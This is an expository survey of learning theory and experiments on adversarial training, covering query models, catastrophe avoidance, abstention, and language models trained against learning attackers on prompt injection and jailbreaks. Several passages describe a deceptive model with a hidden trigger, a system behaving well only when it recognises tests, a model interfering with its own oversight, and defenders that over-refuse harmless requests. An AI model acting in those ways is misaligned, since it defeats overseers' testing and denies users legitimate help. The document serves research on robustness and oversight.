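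Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a learner that knows the perturbation set also knows the correct label of every altered training input. Under the stricter exact-in-the-ball definition, it does not know these labels, so it needs more information than the perturbation set. Gourdeau proves that under this definition, no class can be efficiently learned for every distribution from random examples alone if the attacker can flip even one bit. The only exceptions are trivial classes with at most two rules that disagree on every input.

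For example, suppose one candidate target copies the first bit of the input and the other copies the second. These two bits are always equal in the data, so random examples never distinguish the candidates, and both have zero ordinary error. But the candidates disagree if the attacker flips one of the two bits. On each input, this attack makes any rule the learner outputs wrong for at least one candidate, so the rule's robust error averages at least 50% over the two targets.

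### Local membership queries

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples hardly helps when the target requires some features to be present and others to be absent.

Suppose inputs have 40 bits, all equally likely, and the target requires particular values for 20 of them. A random input meets all 20 conditions about once in a million times, so a rule that labels every input negative has almost no ordinary error. But an attacker that can flip up to 10 bits can make 59% of inputs positive, since that many violate at most 10 conditions, and the rule gets all of these wrong. To do better, the learner must find the 20 conditions, and each negative label rules out only one of about a million possible settings.

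In the proof, the learner also does not know which of two separate groups of 20 bits matters. There are about a trillion pairs of settings for the two groups, and a negative label excludes at most about two million of them. The labels of the 1,024 random examples and 512 queries are very probably all negative, and in that case more than 99% of the pairs remain. The learner can then only guess which of the two rules in the pair is the target.

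If the attacker can flip ρ bits, where ρ is between 2 and a quarter of the number of input bits, then 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries together are not enough to bring the expected robust error below about 6%. This holds even if the learner may query any input, however far from its examples. Without queries, the known lower bound on random examples was already 2^ρ. When ρ is at most about the logarithm of the number of input bits, a polynomial number of random examples is enough under the uniform distribution, and membership queries do not extend this range.

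### Local equivalence queries

Under the stricter definition, a local equivalence query plays the role of a call to the perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a rule and one of its training inputs. If the rule and the target disagree on any input within a fixed number of changes (the query radius) of the submitted one, the learner receives such an input. Otherwise, it receives confirmation that they agree. If the radius covers all inputs, this is Angluin's ordinary equivalence query.

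When the radius equals the attacker's reach, the learner can proceed as in CycleRobust. Gourdeau and colleagues show that with m training examples the learner needs at most about m·L queries. They bound m using the VC dimension of the patterns of robust errors the class can make. For a finite class of N rules, they bound m by (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

Far fewer queries are enough when the target requires some features to be present and others to be absent. The learner can delete violated conditions, as in Angluin's method, so its rule accepts more and more inputs but never one that the target rejects. Once the rule agrees with the target around a training input, it keeps agreeing there, and the learner never has to check that input again. With n features and m training examples, m + 2n queries are enough. For 20 features at 1% robust error and 95% confidence, this is about 2,500 examples and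 2,540 queries, whereas repeated passes could take about 100,000 queries. Angluin's method uses 41 ordinary equivalence queries and needs no random examples, because each query searches all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one.

The number of queries can again be infinite for thresholds on the real line. Gourdeau proves a lower bound of the order of a restricted Littlestone dimension, which considers only mistake trees whose inputs all lie within the attacker's reach of the input at the top. The number becomes finite if the attacker has limited precision, meaning that a counterexample is valid only if the rule and the target disagree everywhere within a distance τ of it. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.001, an adversary can force at most 8 mistakes. For flat boundaries in more dimensions, the bound grows with 1/τ² instead of log(1/τ), so the same precision allows up to a million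 mistakes if all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin.

If the learner's query radius is even one step smaller than the attacker's reach, the learner may fail however many queries it makes. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, but the learner can query only inputs within two flips. One candidate target requires features 1 to 3, the other requires features 1 to 4, and the only input that occurs has no features switched on. Every input within two flips is negative under both candidates, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The candidates disagree when the attacker switches on features 1 to 3, so the learner's expected robust error is at least 50%.

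The same argument works for any class in which two rules agree everywhere within the query radius of some input but disagree somewhere else. It does not work for parity rules, which label an input by whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity rules disagree within one flip of every input, so a radius of 1 is enough to tell them apart. Gourdeau also describes a case in which a radius larger than the attacker's reach greatly increases the number of queries, because the learner may receive counterexamples that the attacker could never use.

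## When the adversary misses failures or is absent from training

If a perfect attack oracle finds no mistake in a rule, the rule has none, but an ordinary search can miss mistakes, so finding nothing proves very little. This matters most when even one failure is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Researchers call the task of avoiding such failures learning with catastrophes. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger credits the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the idea of training an adversary to find such failures.

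### Searching before every episode

In this model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. An oracle, such as a human reviewer, can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the method has failed. But the oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world.

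With unlimited computation, the designers could repair the agent before every episode:

1. They run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, the agent acts in one real episode.

This is close to Angluin's loop, with the agent as the hypothesis and the catastrophic transcript as the counterexample. Each repair gives the agent another example, and a competent online learner eventually stops failing. The number of repairs is therefore at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. In the simplest case, where each episode is a single input, every wrong label is a catastrophe, and the rules are the 1,024 thresholds, 10 repairs are enough.

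An adversary can miss failures because there are too many possible observation sequences to search. An agent that makes 100 yes/no observations in an episode can encounter more than 10^30 different sequences, and each further observation doubles that number.

The argument also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged only outcomes, no such policy would exist, because an environment could show a pedestrian being hit no matter how the car drove. The oracle should therefore call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning one can reasonably expect the agent to handle them. The oracle must also be able to recognize a terrible decision. A very capable agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so the oracle may have to be a team of people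 and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

A practical version replaces the full search with a trained adversary that plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play up to N games. If the adversary causes a catastrophe, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count restarts. The real episode begins once the adversary has lost N games in a row, in the hope that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either.

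But the real world is far more complex than any training procedure. Suppose it takes 2^n seconds to find the n-th failure. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

### What N failed searches establish

Suppose a failure exists and each search finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that N searches all miss it is

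(1 − p)^N.

If each search independently has probability p of finding a failure, the chance that every search misses falls below 5% after 29 searches when p is 10%, 299 when p is 1%, and about three million when p is one in a million.

If p is unknown, no number of failed searches is enough to rule out a failure. After 1,000 of them, a failure with p = 10% is practically ruled out, but one with p = one in a million would still have a 99.9% chance of being missed. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that a failure exists should lower it to about 5% after 300 failed searches if p is 1%, but should leave it at almost exactly 50% if p is one in a million. Failed searches are evidence that p is small, but p can be small because a failure is well hidden. The searches may also all miss the same failures, in which case running the same program again adds no evidence.

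Random tests are easier to interpret. If each test uses an input from the distribution the system will meet in use, p is simply the failure rate, and a small p means that failures will be rare in use as well. Hubinger analyses this case with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in m uses is then

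m / (n + m + 1).

To keep the risk of a failure at 1%, the designers need about 99 times as many tests as uses. If they can tolerate one failure but not two, about nine times as many tests as uses are enough. The calculation doesn't hold if the system can distinguish tests from real use, because it might then behave well only in tests.

### An attacker that never changes

Montasser and colleagues (2021) show that a learner can get a guarantee even from an imperfect attacker, if the attacker's method stays the same and some rule in the class withstands it. The method from the previous section that attacks each fresh example only once also works here, with bounds of the same order.

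A long run of failed attacks by one program is good evidence that the same program will rarely succeed against the rule in future, but this guarantee does not cover other attackers.

A stronger attacker may do much better than the one used in training. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the negative points 1 to 400 and the positive points 600 to 1,023. The attacker in training moves points by up to 20 places, but a later one moves them by up to 80. A rule with threshold 570 withstands every attack in training. The later attacker can push the 50 points from 600 to 649 below the threshold, so the rule's robust error against it is about 6%.

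The number of examples in this result depends on the Littlestone dimension L. RLUA avoided this dependence with a perfect oracle, but Montasser and colleagues note that the same approach does not work with an imperfect attacker. They leave open whether a bound in terms of the VC dimension is possible.

If attacks continue after deployment, the learner can keep updating its rule, provided every successful attack is reported to it with the correct label. Each successful attack then counts as a mistake in online learning, and Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes, even if the attacker studies the current rule or switches to a new method. For the 1,024 thresholds, at most 10 attacks can succeed.

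Montasser and colleagues also use the two-point construction from the previous section to prove a lower bound. For these thresholds, some attacker succeeds about 5 times against any learner, even one that knows the exact distribution of the unaltered inputs. Montasser and colleagues do not know whether extra unaltered examples would reduce the number of successful attacks for other classes.

A limit of L successful attacks is useful for a spam filter, which can recover from a few mistakes, but it does not protect against catastrophes, because the first successful attack may cause one.

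### Failures that no search can construct

For some failures, p is practically zero. Hubinger gives an example from Christiano in which a deceptive model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. Someone may publish the factors after deployment, and the model would then misbehave. Similarly, an adversary can't predict future events in enough detail to build a realistic input.

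Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by having it describe an input instead of producing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and develops the idea into relaxed adversarial training. An overseer estimates the probability that an input fitting the description will occur in use, and the probability that the model will behave unacceptably if it does. The training penalty is based on the product of the two. If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the model would then have a 90% chance of misbehaving, the product is 0.9%.

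The first estimate limits the influence of far-fetched descriptions. Without it, the designers would have to forbid descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because training against them might be impossible even for a model that is safe in practice.

This proposal moves much of the work from the adversary to the overseer. The adversary could submit "an input on which the model misbehaves" and leave the overseer to work out whether such an input exists. The overseer can't test the model on an input that nobody can construct, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the approach is unlikely to work without tools that make these workings transparent enough for the overseer to do this.

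An overseer that is uncertain by default needs little evidence to become suspicious of an opaque model. Confirming that a model is safe is much harder, because the overseer must become confident that it contains no hidden trigger. Hubinger considers the most critical condition to be that a model exists that is competitive, safe and transparent enough for an overseer to verify, and that training can find it.

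In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer consists of people who consult the model they are judging, so a deceptive model could interfere with its own oversight. One remedy is to consult an earlier version of the model that the overseers already trust. Another risk is that repeated training against the overseers' findings will remove only the failures their tools can detect.

One informal argument makes the overseer's task look more feasible. Carrying out a harmful plan takes skill, and a part of the model that is never active during training cannot acquire it. The parts behind a deliberate failure should therefore also be active on ordinary training inputs, where an overseer could examine them. Neither this argument nor Hubinger's proposal bounds the number of examples or descriptions that training would need.

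### Catastrophes as a bandit problem

Bounds exist for simpler models based on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and observes the result. Here, the options are policies. The learner tries them in simulation, where catastrophes do no harm, and then must deploy one. A policy's payoff is its reward, at most 1, minus its probability of catastrophe divided by a tolerance τ. If τ is one in a million, a catastrophe cancels a million units of reward.

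A standard bandit algorithm needs on the order of K/(τ²ε²) trials to find a policy within ε of the best, because the payoffs range over an interval of length 1/τ. If the goal is only to find a policy that is never catastrophic, then for a fixed ε, on the order of 1/τ trials per policy are enough, since one catastrophe rules a policy out, but that is still a million trials per policy in the example.

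The learner can get by with far fewer trials if it has a rough idea of where catastrophes happen. Suppose it draws test inputs from a guessed distribution that gives each dangerous input at least 1/a of the probability it has among actual catastrophes. With a capped penalty, the learner then needs only order K·a²/ε² trials, regardless of τ. For a = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor of 10^12 that came from 1/τ² falls to 144.

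This condition has to hold for the catastrophes of every policy. In effect, the learner must already have a lower bound on p for each kind of failure, which is the information that was missing when the searches failed. A guess that leaves out one kind of failure gives no lower bound for that kind. The model also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of inputs in use and that at least one policy carries no risk.

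In a second bandit model, an adversary chooses the situation in each of T rounds, and the learner decides whether to use the round as a harmless test. The learner receives estimates of how often it should test. These must never be too low, and their sum can exceed the true total by at most a constant factor. The learner's number of tests and its total loss compared with the best policy are then both of order T^(5/6), again regardless of τ. Ignoring constants, the learner tests in a tenth of the rounds when T is a million and in 1% of them when T is a trillion. The learner again gets most of what it would need to know about catastrophes from the estimates.

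*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has a mentor instead of harmless tests. In each round the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of the chances for each round. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, so to keep its overall chance high, its risk per round has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

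Plaut and colleagues show that in general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable online, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety over a long enough run, while the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero. The basic idea, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, is that the agent acts on its own in states similar to those it has already asked about and asks for help in the others.

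### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A learner without a mentor can still decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that has no adversary in training but may face arbitrary inputs afterwards. It receives labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which may be completely different. It outputs a rule and a set of inputs on which it abstains. In what the paper calls PQ learning, the probability of a wrong answer on Q plus the probability of abstaining on P must be at most ε. The target belongs to a known class with VC dimension d and does not change.

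The learner must be able to abstain, because otherwise Q could consist of a single input that it gets wrong, repeated. It also needs the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose the target is positive on one interval and all the training examples are negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between them. A learner that abstained in every gap would hardly ever answer, but one that sees the test inputs can limit its abstentions to the gaps that contain suspiciously many of them.

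Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class:

1. The learner fits a rule h to the labelled examples.
2. It looks for a rival rule in the class that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting those it has already rejected.
3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two rules disagree and repeats step 2. If not, it stops.

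The target agrees with h on the training examples. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs and the learner still accepted them, the target would be a suitable rival, so the learner would not stop. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The method works even if an attacker sees the labelled data and h before choosing the test inputs, because the learner decides where to abstain only after seeing those inputs.

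Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from P. But the region it rejects depends on up to 1/ε rival rules, and each rule adds about d to the region's complexity. Keeping the abstention rate within ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with d/ε for ordinary learning. For d = 1 and 95% confidence, the explicit bound guarantees at most 2% errors on Q and at most 1% abstentions on P with about 1.2 million labelled and 1.2 million unlabelled inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that order d/ε² labelled examples are necessary for some classes. If an attacker chooses the test inputs, the learner also needs order d/ε² test inputs.

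### What abstention costs

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on Q, and the learner may reject every test input if they have nothing in common with the training data. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If an attacker has replaced 30% of the test inputs, the learner may abstain on slightly more than 30%, but it still abstains on few of the inputs that the attacker didn't replace.

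Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent a group of people, because it may abstain mostly on that group. They also find that when the best rule has an error of η on both distributions, the combined rate of errors and abstentions can't in general be lower than order √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), instead assign a fixed penalty to every abstention. Another kind of learner may refuse the whole test set if it differs too much from the training data. Patel and colleagues have shown that this kind of learning is equivalent to PQ learning when the training distribution can be anything, as reported in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026).

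Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend abstention to agents that imitate an expert. The agent sees the expert's observations and actions in a training environment but only the observations in the test environment. For example, a driving system might have dashcam footage from a new city but no record of the steering. The agent follows one policy that fits the training data and stops as soon as any of a small set of rival policies would act differently.

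For experts that always act the same way in the same state, this takes on the order of ln|Π|/ε² recordings from each environment, up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million policies and ε = 1%, this is about 138,000 if the constants are 1. The number does not grow with episode length if the total cost of an episode is bounded. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the bound by the square of the number of steps.

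The agent's regret counts only what happens before it stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over in a blizzard, but many systems have no safe way to stop halfway through a task.

### Mistakes and abstentions in a mixed stream

PQ learning starts with labelled data known to come from P, but the learner in the adversarial injection model has no such data. It receives a stream of T inputs, most of which may be clean random draws, but an adversary can insert as many of its own as it likes. The learner predicts or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs were clean. Every mistake counts against the learner, while abstentions count only on clean inputs.

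If the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs, it can use an algorithm by Blanchard and colleagues that makes at most order d·log T mistakes over T inputs and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. For d = 1 and a million inputs, it makes at most 48 mistakes. The bound also covers thresholds on the real line, where an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner that is not allowed to abstain.

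Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some classes with d = 1, every learner that does not know the distribution has an expected total of at least order √T mistakes and clean abstentions. Their construction divides the stream into about √T blocks. One block is clean, and the adversary fills the others with inputs that look just like clean ones. In each block, one of about √T possible inputs is positive. Each abstention adds about 1/√T to the expected total, because the current block is clean with about that probability. Each prediction of "negative" adds about the same amount, because the input is the positive one with about that probability. What the learner finds out in one block does not help it identify the positive input in the next, so these amounts add up to order √T over the whole stream.

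Blanchard and colleagues then worked out how far a learner can exchange one kind of error for the other when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its expected clean abstentions to order d·T^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better. With d = 1, a million inputs and the constants for an unknown distribution set to 1, the options include the following:

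| Distribution of clean inputs | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known | At most 48 | At most 2 on average |
| Unknown, α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unknown, α = 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Unknown, α = 1/6 | 10 | 100,000 |

At α = 0, the lower bound applies to learners that must make almost no mistakes, as when each mistake would be a catastrophe. For the hardest classes, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below a small constant must abstain on a number of clean inputs proportional to T, however long the stream is.

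## Experiments with neural networks and adversarially chosen inputs

The bounds in the earlier sections describe the hardest data for a class of rules. To find out whether an adversary also helps on less extreme data, researchers train neural networks with and without one. Since mid-2025, four groups have trained language models against an attacker that keeps learning, and compared them with models that faced fixed attacks or an attacker that had stopped learning. In all four comparisons, attacks succeeded less often on most tests after training against the learning attacker. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. With the same number of training examples, attacks succeeded 15% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 6% after training on attacks from a learning attacker.

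In these experiments, the attacker is a language model. It writes a text, the defender responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be another language model or a program that checks, for example, whether a password has left the system. Reinforcement learning then adjusts each model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The defender isn't given the correct response at this stage, so a judged attempt is the closest thing to a labelled example. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that produce the intended behaviour in the defender.

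### An attacker that keeps learning

The newest comparison concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both attacker and defender. The attacker was first trained to write tasks, using about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial. Both models were then trained on 12,000 starting scenarios, half of them harmless. For each scenario, the attacker writes several complete tasks, each with the user's request, the tools and the information the tools return. The defender gains a point for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's average score.

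In the comparison arm, the attacker stops learning once it can write valid tasks. It still writes new tasks throughout the defender's training, so the defender faces a fixed method of attack rather than a fixed list of prompts. The arms differ only in whether the attacker keeps learning, so the two defenders should see similar numbers of tasks.

| Test | Original model | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
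|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| ALFWorld, ordinary tasks completed | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| ToolHop, ordinary questions answered | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% |

The paper's headline figure for Agent-SafetyBench is 17.8%, but this includes a weighting scheme that the frozen-attacker arm lacked. The scheme gives more influence to tasks on which the defender's results vary between attempts. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injections, the frozen attacker reduced the success rate from 22.2% to 6.7%, and the full method lowered it only slightly further, to 6.2%.

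Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 100 new scenarios. The final attacker succeeded against the original model 92.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the attacker before it started learning from the defender. The defender improved a great deal while training with the attacker, but the final attacker still succeeded against the final defender 49.8% of the time.

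This attacker can write any task, so it is similar to the adversary in an equivalence query, except that it can miss failures and the judge can be wrong about what the attacker finds.

### The same number of examples

Zhang and colleagues give the attacker less freedom, letting it insert text only at certain places in what the tools return, such as a product description on a web page. If one insertion fails, the attacker can see how the defender reacted and change the next. This attacker resembles the imperfect attacker that looks for a harmful change to a given input.

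They trained an attacker and a defender together, both starting from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They then used the trained attackers against two other language models, the teachers, and recorded the teachers' attempts at their tasks. Programs checked each recording and kept it only if the teacher had finished the task and resisted the attack. The defender then learned to imitate the recordings that were kept, which are much closer to labelled examples than a judge's score is.

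The experiment varied both the defender's starting point and the attacks in the recordings to separate their effects. All four arms used the same teachers, number of recordings and number of training updates. The full method used 5,760 recordings. The test consisted of 1,187 cases with an attacker that adapted to the defender during each task but did not learn from one task to the next.

| Defender before imitation | Attacks in the recordings | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
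|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Fixed | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Original model | From trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Trained with an attacker | Fixed | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Trained with an attacker | From trained attackers | 0.25% | 75.4% |

Without an attack, the defender completed between 79% and 80% of tasks in all four arms, so the better resistance did not noticeably lower its completion rate. But the equal number of recordings does not include the work of producing the attackers, which took 3,995 recorded attacks and reinforcement learning on 12,705 task set-ups.

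Reinforcement learning alone made a smaller difference. After the defender was trained against fixed attack templates, 31.0% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. Training with a learning attacker reduced this to 28.1%, and adding earlier versions of both models as opponents reduced it to 25.8%. The fixed templates succeeded between 4% and 5% of the time against all three defenders, so a test with fixed attacks would have shown little difference between them.

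The final defender also resisted some further attacks. Four earlier attackers each made two attempts at every case, and at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 23.0% for the defender trained only on fixed attacks. Zhang and colleagues then froze the defender and kept training an attacker against it, but the success rate never rose above 0.6%. The improvement was smaller on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark on which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks. The success rate there fell from 37.4% for the original model to 14.1%, compared with a fall from 41.3% to 0.2% on the paper's own adaptive test. All the attackers used in training had the same base model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses that these missed.

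### Rewriting harmful requests

Two earlier comparisons concern jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it. The attacker rewrites a given request, and a judge penalizes rewrites that change the request's intent, so the correct behaviour (answering or refusing) stays the same. As before, the attacker searches imperfectly for a harmful change to a labelled input, but now any change that preserves the meaning is allowed.

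Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate attacker. In the comparison arm, the attacker learned only to write in the right format, not to attack successfully. Both arms had the same pool of requests and the same limit of 48 hours or 1,000 training steps of 32 requests each, so they used about the same amount of data.

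In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both attacker and defender, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The comparison model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. The comparison is uneven because self-play produced 50% more training samples. The following figures are for Qwen2.5-14B, with some ordinary conversations added to both models' training data.

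| Attack success on unseen prompts | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, original model | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 8.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 6.4% | 37.2% | 10.6% |

The two studies used different judges, so the figures are comparable only within each study. On WildJailbreak, the model of Paulus and colleagues improved by 61 percentage points, and by 53 even when the attacker was fixed. Other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. When the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When the training texts came from the latest version of each model instead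 of a running average of recent versions, it rose to 49.5%.

Neither study trained its model against every kind of attack. Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that wrote only readable text. Their training reduced the success rates of two attack methods that write readable prompts from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of a method that adds meaningless strings of characters fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%.

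### When the attacks all look alike

An attacker that has found one successful trick may keep reusing it, and training on its attacks can then make a defender worse at resisting others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on a set of fixed attacks, with and without added attacks from an adaptive attacker. The added attacks were mostly variations on two templates. Including them made attacks like those in training less successful, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, even though the defender had more training examples.

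An attacker that keeps producing similar inputs has much the same effect as the earlier adversary that kept returning rare inputs. Random counterexamples avoid this problem because they are drawn from all of the learner's errors.

It is still unclear whether training the attacker and defender together keeps the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from self-play. But Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), who used a different reinforcement learning method, found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that attacks tended to become less varied even when the defender kept learning. They tried two recent techniques for preserving variety, but these did not solve the problem, and they warn that the loss of variety may limit the defender's resistance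 to unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI tries to keep its attacker GPT‑Red versatile by training it against many different defenders at once. In each exercise, GPT‑Red can change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It can try an attack on the defender, read the result and revise the attack before submitting it. In an experiment with another attacker, OpenAI found that revising attacks in this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. The calculation in the previous section assumes that every search has the same probability p of finding a failure, so it underestimates an attacker that learns from its failed attempts.

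People are also a weak substitute for a thorough search. OpenAI reports that, in a set of scenarios GPT‑Red had not trained on, human testers found a successful attack on GPT‑5.1 in 13% of them and GPT‑Red found one in 84%. The human testers therefore missed a working attack in at least 71% of the scenarios.

After OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks, only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against it. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT‑5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. Neither figure shows how much of these large improvements came from the adversarial data. The 0.05% was measured with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, and successive models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also doesn't compare the results with those from training on an equal number of ordinary examples.

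### Losses on ordinary tasks

A model can resist attacks by refusing almost everything, so most of these studies also reward the defender for being useful. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities in GPT‑5.6. The defender trained with the full method of Wang and colleagues completed 43.7% of the ordinary tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 30.3% for the original model. Its accuracy in choosing the right tool commands stayed at about 66%.

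When Wang and colleagues applied their weighting scheme only to the attacker's training, the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 14.1%, the lowest of any version. This version was not the most useful, however, because the defender completed only 29.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, about as many as the original model.

Paulus and colleagues saw a larger loss with Llama 3.1 8B. The share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On another test of harmless requests, the share rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller drop on the WildJailbreak requests, from 100% to 94.4%.

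In the study by Liu and colleagues, safety training caused the losses whether the attacker was fixed or learning. The original 14B model scored 36.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions. Training on fixed attacks reduced the score to 22.5, and self-play reduced it to 21.0. When Liu and colleagues mixed in examples from a set of 30,000 ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, the scores recovered to 35.5 with fixed attacks and 38.1 with self-play.

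These ordinary examples serve the same purpose as the correctly classified inputs that Głuch and Urbanke's learner requests in each round, but the researchers choose the examples without knowing which correct answers are most at risk.

### Adversarial images close to real ones

Researchers asked whether adversarial examples improve accuracy on ordinary inputs long before they trained language models this way. A standard attack on an image adds a faint pattern that no real photograph would contain. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, wanted adversarial images that could plausibly have been in the dataset. For each class, they trained a generator, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of that class. They then changed the list until the classifier misclassified the picture. A picture from the shirt generator should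 still show a shirt, so it keeps its label.

They call this on-manifold adversarial training, where the manifold is the set of realistic images. With the same number of training images, it gave a lower error on ordinary test images than standard training. Głuch and Urbanke used the original code to repeat part of the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. They compared standard training, standard adversarial training and the on-manifold version at several sample sizes. The on-manifold version had the lowest error on ordinary test images at most sizes. The success rate of on-manifold attacks also fell faster with this version than with the other two methods.

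Each classifier in the comparison is trained on the same number of labelled images, but the generators also need labelled images for training. The total number of labels is therefore equal only if the generators are trained on no images beyond those the classifier has.

Głuch and Urbanke cite this experiment in support of their theorem, but they caution that the images may not be distributed like random errors. They also acknowledge that their algorithm differs from the usual way of training a network. Another possible explanation for the lower error is that the generators provide extra realistic images, which might help even if no attacker selected them.

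### People who write questions to fool a model

It is hard to define which changes to a text preserve its label, so several earlier studies paid people to act as the adversary. This setup resembles an equivalence query with an imperfect adversary, because the people see a model's answers and write inputs that it gets wrong, along with the correct labels.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) used a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote statements that the model misjudged, and others checked the labels. The researchers repeated this for three rounds with stronger models and collected about 163,000 training examples. When training sets were the same size, models trained partly on adversarial data did better on the adversarial tests. Adding the adversarial data to the ordinary data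 did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary tests. A strong model trained on all the data still got only 44% of the third round's test examples right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

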